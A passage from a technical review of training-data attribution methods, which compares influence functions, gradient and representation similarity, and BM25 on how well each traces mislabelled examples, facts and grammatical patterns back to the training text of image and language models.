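Influence did worse here than Euclidean distance between raw inputs. Hanawa and colleagues traced the failure to a few training examples with very long gradients. Suppose the test gradient has length 1. A typical training example, with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the test gradient, has a dot product of 0.9. An outlier with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of only 0.05 has a dot product of 2.5, so it ranks first for almost any test example whose gradient points even slightly in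 the same direction.

The dot product of representations has the same weakness, and dividing by length improves it too. Comparing influence with cosine similarity therefore changes both the vectors and whether their lengths count. Outliers of this kind could also explain why LiSSA did worse than chance at finding harmful examples in Llama 2. Li and colleagues' 2024 comparison did not include the cosine of gradients, so we can't tell whether that measure would have found the harmful examples.

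A method can fail these tests and still correctly estimate the effect of removing an example. In Koh and Liang's estimates for the Inception model, some of the most helpful training images for classifying a fish were of dogs. If retraining confirmed this, a method that correctly ranked a dog first would fail the same-class test. Hanawa and colleagues chose the two class requirements to measure whether an explanation would convince a user, and recommend the cosine of gradients for that purpose.

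The first requirement is that a measure should rank training examples differently when the trained network is replaced with a random one. Influence met it, as did Euclidean distance and cosine in the last hidden layer. Measures based on raw inputs can't meet it because they don't use the model. Combining all the hidden layers also failed, because on some datasets the trained and random rankings had a correlation above 0.7. Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated the test on BERT with mixed results. On SST, the correlation was −0.296 for influence and between 0.005 and 0.056 for representation similarity.

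They also checked whether each measure ranks a training example first when the same example is used as the test example. Euclidean distance and cosine between representations always did. Distance can hardly fail this check, since an example is at distance zero from itself. On SST, the cosine of gradients ranked the example first 95.9% of the time, but influence did so only 0.01% of the time. Influence need not rank it first, because the gradient is close to zero for an example that the model already fits well.

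Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether each method could reveal a shortcut that a model had learned. Models trained on MNLI tend to decide that one sentence follows from another if the two share many words. For test pairs that the model got wrong in this way, the researchers measured the word overlap in the training pair that each method ranked highest. The average overlap was 0.56 for cosine similarity between representations, 0.55 for the cosine of gradients, 0.43 for influence and 0.40 for random choice.

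Cosine similarity in a general sentence model without fine-tuning gave only 0.38, so this result depended on the classifier's own representation, not just the text. Like the class tests, it doesn't show that removing the selected pairs would remove the shortcut.

### Adding the missing factors to similarity

In their 2026 paper, Li and colleagues added the training and behaviour signals that representation similarity leaves out, to see how much of the gap they would close. For the mislabelled CIFAR-10 images and ResNet-18, we can put these scores next to those of the gradient methods:

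| Score, with trusted loss | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Representation similarity | 0.218 |
| Similarity with both signals | 0.306 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.401 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 |

The training signal accounts for the first improvement. On its own it raised the score to 0.337, slightly higher than the score with both signals, while the behaviour signal alone gave 0.221. This makes sense because the planted error is in the training label, which plain similarity doesn't use.

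Gradient similarity improves on this, probably because it includes the last block of the network as well as the final layer. LiSSA then adds the inverse Hessian. The rows come from separate runs (similarity scored 0.216 in the main experiment) and differ in more than one respect, so the effect of each change is only approximate.

The signals made a much bigger difference for Qwen3-8B. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on 5,000 science questions, including 500 in which they had changed only the answer. In one example, the explanation correctly gives the length of a car key as two inches, but the answer is the letter for two feet. Similarity alone was no better than chance at finding the changed examples, with an average precision of 0.100. Adding both signals raised the score to 0.984 in the best of the four layers tested and above 0.97 in the other two middle layers, but only to 0.557 at best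 in the last layer.

For another 500 examples, they kept the correct answer and replaced the explanation with one from a different question. Adding both signals raised the average precision for these examples from 0.102 to 0.509, a smaller gain. Gradient similarity did better, at 0.596, when it used only the loss on the explanation.

Neither signal was enough by itself for the changed answers. In the middle layers, adding just one signal gave an average precision of 0.052, well below chance. When a tenth of the examples are planted errors, 0.052 is the lowest possible score, which a ranking gets by putting every planted error at the bottom. If that figure is right, one signal already separated the wrong answers from the rest, and the other was needed to get the direction of the ranking right. But the published scores for the two signals are identical in every layer, although one signal depends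 on the training example and the other on the test example, so the scores may be wrong.

The evidence on the inverse Hessian is less consistent. On BERT, Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that influence and gradient similarity gave similar rankings, and suggested that the Hessian may be unnecessary. But they had used a large scaling factor to help LiSSA converge, which can make influence behave like gradient similarity. With trusted loss, LiSSA was clearly better than gradient similarity on ResNet-18, but the two were almost equal on VGG-19 and MobileNetV2. Li and colleagues used the same solver settings for ResNet-18 throughout, with damping of 0.05 and 50 steps. They did not report how the scores changed with less damping or more steps, so the nearly equal scores could mean either that the curvature was unimportant or that the solver barely used it.

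## Does influence find what a language model learned from?

When a language model completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", asking where it learned this can mean asking which training documents state the fact, or which ones made the model more likely to answer "Warsaw". If a thousand documents state the fact, removing one of them may change nothing. A report on the weather in Warsaw doesn't state the fact, but it may make "Warsaw" a more likely answer. Influence estimates a document's effect on the answer, so it may not be a good way to find documents that state the fact.

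### Searching by shared words

The usual baseline for finding text that states a fact is BM25, a formula from 1990s search engines. It scores a document $d$ by the words it shares with a query $q$, and rare words count for more:

$$\text{BM25}(q,d) = \sum_{w \in q} \ln\!\Big(1 + \frac{n - n_w + 0.5}{n_w + 0.5}\Big)\,\frac{f\,(k_1+1)}{f + k_1(1-b+b\,\ell)}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of documents, $n_w$ is the number that contain the word $w$, $f$ is how often $w$ occurs in $d$, and $\ell$ is the length of $d$ divided by the average length. The constants $k_1$ and $b$ limit the advantage of repeated words and long documents. In a collection of a million documents, a word has a weight of 9.2 if it appears in 100 of them, 4.6 if it appears in 10,000, and 0.1 if it appears in 900,000.

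A sentence that states a fact about Warsaw and Poland nearly always contains both names, and names are rare words, so BM25 ranks such sentences highly. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it has no information about which of these sentences affected the model's answer. It also ignores the meaning of the words it matches. *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on fact tracing, gives the example of a query that says a company's network reaches more than 100 million visitors a month. BM25's second result gave the figure as over 95 million, which the paper counts as a contradiction. BM25 also became much less accurate when the text was paraphrased.

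Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, built the first benchmark for this task. They looked for facts a pretrained model didn't know, then fine-tuned it on sentences stating them, so they knew which text had taught each fact. BM25 beat both a gradient method (TracIn, using cosines) and representation similarity, even though the researchers had tuned the choice of layers and checkpoints for those two.

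Akyürek and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model may already have been close to predicting some of the facts correctly, in which case fine-tuning changed it little and left little for a gradient method to detect. The queries and the training sentences also shared many words. To remove both effects, they invented 5,000 entities with four names each, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", and varied the wording of the relations between them. The gradient and representation methods were much more competitive on these facts.

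The benchmark is also limited because it gave a method credit for finding any correct training example, whether or not that example had changed the model's answer. Each real fact had 83 correct examples on average.

### Retrieval and influence at pretraining scale

*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) presents TrackStar, a compressed-gradient method for tracing facts, and measures retrieval and influence separately. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues pretrained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of web text with 160 billion tokens. They then used 5,415 facts to compare TrackStar with BM25, TRAK and Gecko, a separate model that turns text into vectors for nearest-neighbour search.

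Their main retrieval score is the mean reciprocal rank. If the first passage that states the fact is in fourth place, the query scores 1/4, and the final score is the average over all queries. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, and TrackStar was better than earlier gradient methods. Part of the difficulty is the size of the search. TRAK scored 0.401 when it picked the right sentences from among about 300 distractors per query, but only 0.001 when it searched 19.6 million sentences. Akyürek and colleagues had also used small sets of candidates, so their results may overstate how well gradient methods would do in a full search.

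*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Laura Ruis and colleagues, 2025) also found that influence often misses documents that support a fact. Sindlinger and colleagues report that it used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and that such documents were among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. The result doesn't show whether the method failed or the documents had little effect.

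Chang and colleagues measure effects with a test they call the tail-patch, the same one-step test as in the 70-billion-parameter experiment with LoRIF. They train the model for one more step on a single retrieved passage and measure how much the probability of the correct answer changes. If the probability of "Warsaw" rises from 0.20 to 0.21, the passage scores 0.01. They average this score over the ten highest-ranked passages for each fact. TrackStar did best, ahead of both BM25 and Gecko's nearest neighbours. The passages that state a fact most plainly are therefore not always the ones that raise its probability most.

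However, the tail-patch test favours gradient methods because gradient similarity, unlike BM25, approximates the effect of one small step of plain gradient descent. TrackStar also rescales each gradient with statistics from the optimizer used in pretraining, which brings it closer to the step used in the test.

A passage the model learned a fact from during pretraining can also get a low score, because a model that already knows the fact well may have little left to learn from that passage. The search over 19.6 million sentences used Wikipedia abstracts rather than C4, so that version of the test can't identify the text the model learned from. Chang and colleagues chose the test because pretraining the model again without selected passages would have taken too much compute.

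Chang and colleagues also found that the gap between the two goals narrowed with scale. The passages that TrackStar ranked highest were more likely to state the fact when the model had more parameters and was trained on more data.

### Training with and without the text

With smaller models, researchers can check what a model depends on by retraining it. Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then retrained them from the same starting parameters without the text that carries a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the retrained model got wrong. For these items, they checked whether three gradient methods and BM25 could find the removed text among about five million sentences. Of the gradient methods, GradSim takes the cosine of compressed gradients without a Hessian, while TrackStar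 and K-FAC add different estimates of curvature.

Each grammatical test item is a pair of sentences, one correct and one incorrect:

- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself".
- Polarity items, words that usually need a negation: "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore".
- Quantifiers after "there": "There are few cars", not "There are all cars".
- Word order in questions: "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?".

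Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one. This cancels much of the effect of what the two sentences have in common, such as their topic. The last three columns give the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that contained the pattern, for the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

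| Pattern | Accuracy with the text → without it | Pairs kept | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% → 49.9% | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Polarity items | 86.0% → 54.0% | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" | 98.1% → 91.3% | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions | 58.7% → 44.5% | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

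K-FAC did best on all four patterns. But estimating curvature didn't always help. TrackStar, which also estimates it, found less than half as many of the question sentences as GradSim, which doesn't. Refining the estimate with EK-FAC made little difference in a smaller search, where EK-FAC averaged 56.1% over the four patterns and K-FAC averaged 55.9%.

BM25 found the reflexive sentences 100% of the time, did about as well as K-FAC on questions, and did worse than the best gradient method on the other two patterns. Its perfect score is probably due to the design of the test. The two sentences in a reflexive pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their BM25 scores leaves mainly the match on a word like "himself", and the removed sentences all contained such words. The sentences in the pair with "anymore" differ in "not", so subtracting their scores favours sentences with a negation,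 most of which have no polarity item such as "anymore".

K-FAC's successes also depended largely on shared words. Of the reflexive sentences it found, 96.3% contained the same pronoun as the test sentence. For polarity items the figure was 79.0%.

Some of the errors may come from the labels. For word order in questions, Sindlinger and colleagues checked 100 candidate sentences by hand. Only 62% of the sentences the filter selected had the pattern, and the filter missed 38% of the sentences that had it. A perfect attribution method would therefore not score 100% against these labels.

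### Facts are harder to isolate

For facts, Sindlinger and colleagues used a benchmark of 7,731 relations, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. A model counted as having learned a fact if it ranked the right answer first in three different wordings. They considered only facts whose two entities appeared together in at least ten training sentences. For each fact the model had learned, they removed the training sentences that mention both entities, and those that mention just one if that entity was not too common.

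Filtering removed much less knowledge of facts than of grammar. Accuracy fell from 18.8% to 15.1% for the 5.6-billion-token model and from 20.5% to 17.3% for a model trained on Wikipedia. Of the 113 facts the first model had learned, its filtered version still got 61 right. The filtered Wikipedia model still got 398 of 659 right. The filtered models may have guessed these answers from how common the entities were, or learned them from sentences the filter missed.

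That left 52 and 261 facts that seemed to depend on the removed text. Some of these may have been lost by chance, because the filtered models also got 30 and 158 facts right that the full models had got wrong. One explanation for the gains is that removing text about Warsaw makes a model less likely to answer Warsaw instead of Prague when the question is about the Czech Republic. But Sindlinger and colleagues trained only one model per condition and shuffled the data separately each time, so ordinary variation between runs probably accounts for some of the losses and gains.

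TrackStar did best, with 35% of its ten highest-ranked sentences mentioning both entities for the first model and 26% for the Wikipedia model. K-FAC was close behind. These rates are far above chance, since the sentences removed for all the learned facts together made up only about 1% of either corpus. BM25 scored lower, but the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" leaves only the match on the two country names, so any sentence about France scores well. BM25 improved substantially when the ranking used only the correct sentence, which is what someone tracing a real answer would normally have. The study didn't test representation similarity.

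Most of the other highly ranked sentences had some connection to the fact. In K-FAC's top ten for the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences mentioned only one of the two entities and 19% mentioned both. An overlapping 22% were fragments with no main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to dividing each gradient by its length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short sentence.

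### Influential text without the fact

A document can correctly rank highly without stating the fact. Chang and colleagues found that many such passages appeared to strengthen the model's priors about common names, entities or types of relation. Others may support the fact indirectly. For example, Akyürek and colleagues point out that a model could learn that Obama was born in Hawaii from text saying he was born in Honolulu. But the document could also rank highly because of an inaccurate Hessian, a very long gradient or, as with the date from Buenos Aires, the way the scores are normalised. Reading the document won't settle which explanation is right, because a document can have a plausible connection to the fact without having affected the model's prediction.

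Removing documents and retraining can show whether a model learned from them. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, using models with 67 million parameters trained on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by how much they supported the model's preference for correct sentences over incorrect ones. They then set aside every sentence that their filter identified as containing the pattern, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

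For comparison, they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, and the 60,000 that BM25 ranked highest for the vocabulary of the test sentences. Neither group contained sentences with the pattern. When at least 60,000 sentences contained the pattern, they also removed a random 60,000 of those. They retrained each model with the same starting parameters and data order as its original, and repeated the experiment from five different starting points. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs they hadn't used to select the text.

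Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing random ones for all 15 patterns and all five starting points. The median extra loss was about 12 percentage points. These are the average accuracies for the five patterns with all the comparisons:

| Pattern | Nothing removed | Random | BM25 | Containing the pattern | Influential, without the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
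| Verb agrees with its subject | 92.6% | 93.1% | 93.0% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
| Same, across a relative clause | 73.6% | 76.5% | 78.2% | 69.1% | 64.2% |
| Same, across another noun | 90.1% | 90.1% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 80.4% |
| Passive verbs | 86.9% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Phrases such as "at least 5" | 74.6% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 40.1% |

Removing the influential sentences without the pattern lowered accuracy more than removing an equal number of random sentences with it. This doesn't show that indirect evidence is generally more important, because only the sentences without the pattern were chosen for their influence. In most cases, many sentences with the pattern also remained in the training data. But for agreement across a relative clause, the random sample contained 87% of all the sentences with the pattern, and removing it still lowered accuracy less than half as much as removing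 the influential sentences.

Shared vocabulary doesn't explain the result. Removing the BM25 group usually changed accuracy very little, and the influential sentences shared only slightly more words with the test sentences than random ones did. The influential sentences did share grammatical structure with the pattern. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" supports sentences where a reflexive pronoun has to agree with a more distant subject.

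The effects were also specific to each pattern. Removing the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by a median of 0.3, so the sentences weren't just helping the model learn English in general.

A test that accepts only sentences that contain the pattern would have treated most of this text as errors. Sentences with the pattern typically made up about 6% of the 60,000 most influential, and never more than about a third. Their share was often much higher near the top of the ranking. For quantifiers after "there", 90% of the first 100 sentences contained the pattern, close to K-FAC's result for the same pattern in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment.

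Some of the largest drops in accuracy are hard to interpret as lost knowledge of grammar. A model that had learned nothing about a pattern should get about half the pairs right, but accuracy on phrases such as "at least 5" fell to 40.1%. On sentences such as "It's herself who Karen criticized", it fell from 55.4% to 6.3%, which means the model almost always scored the wrong sentence higher. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that for patterns the models had barely learned, the removal may only have changed how they scored the fixed templates of the test sentences.

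The filters also let some direct examples through. The filter for agreement between words such as "those" and their nouns matched only nouns from the test sentences, so "those products" counted as indirect evidence. Part of the effect may therefore come from direct examples, although these would still be correct results for influence.

If removing a group of documents has no more effect than removing random ones, the influence scores may be wrong, or the remaining documents may have taught the model the same thing. A larger effect shows that the group matters, but not that every document in it does.

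For facts, the corresponding experiment would remove only the highly ranked sentences that mention only one of the fact's two entities, retrain, and compare the result with removing random sentences that mention the same entity. Sindlinger and colleagues removed many of these highly ranked sentences together with sentences that mention both entities, so their retraining results can't show how much each kind contributed. They counted a sentence as a success only if it mentioned both entities, so some of the sentences they scored as misses may have helped the model learn the fact.
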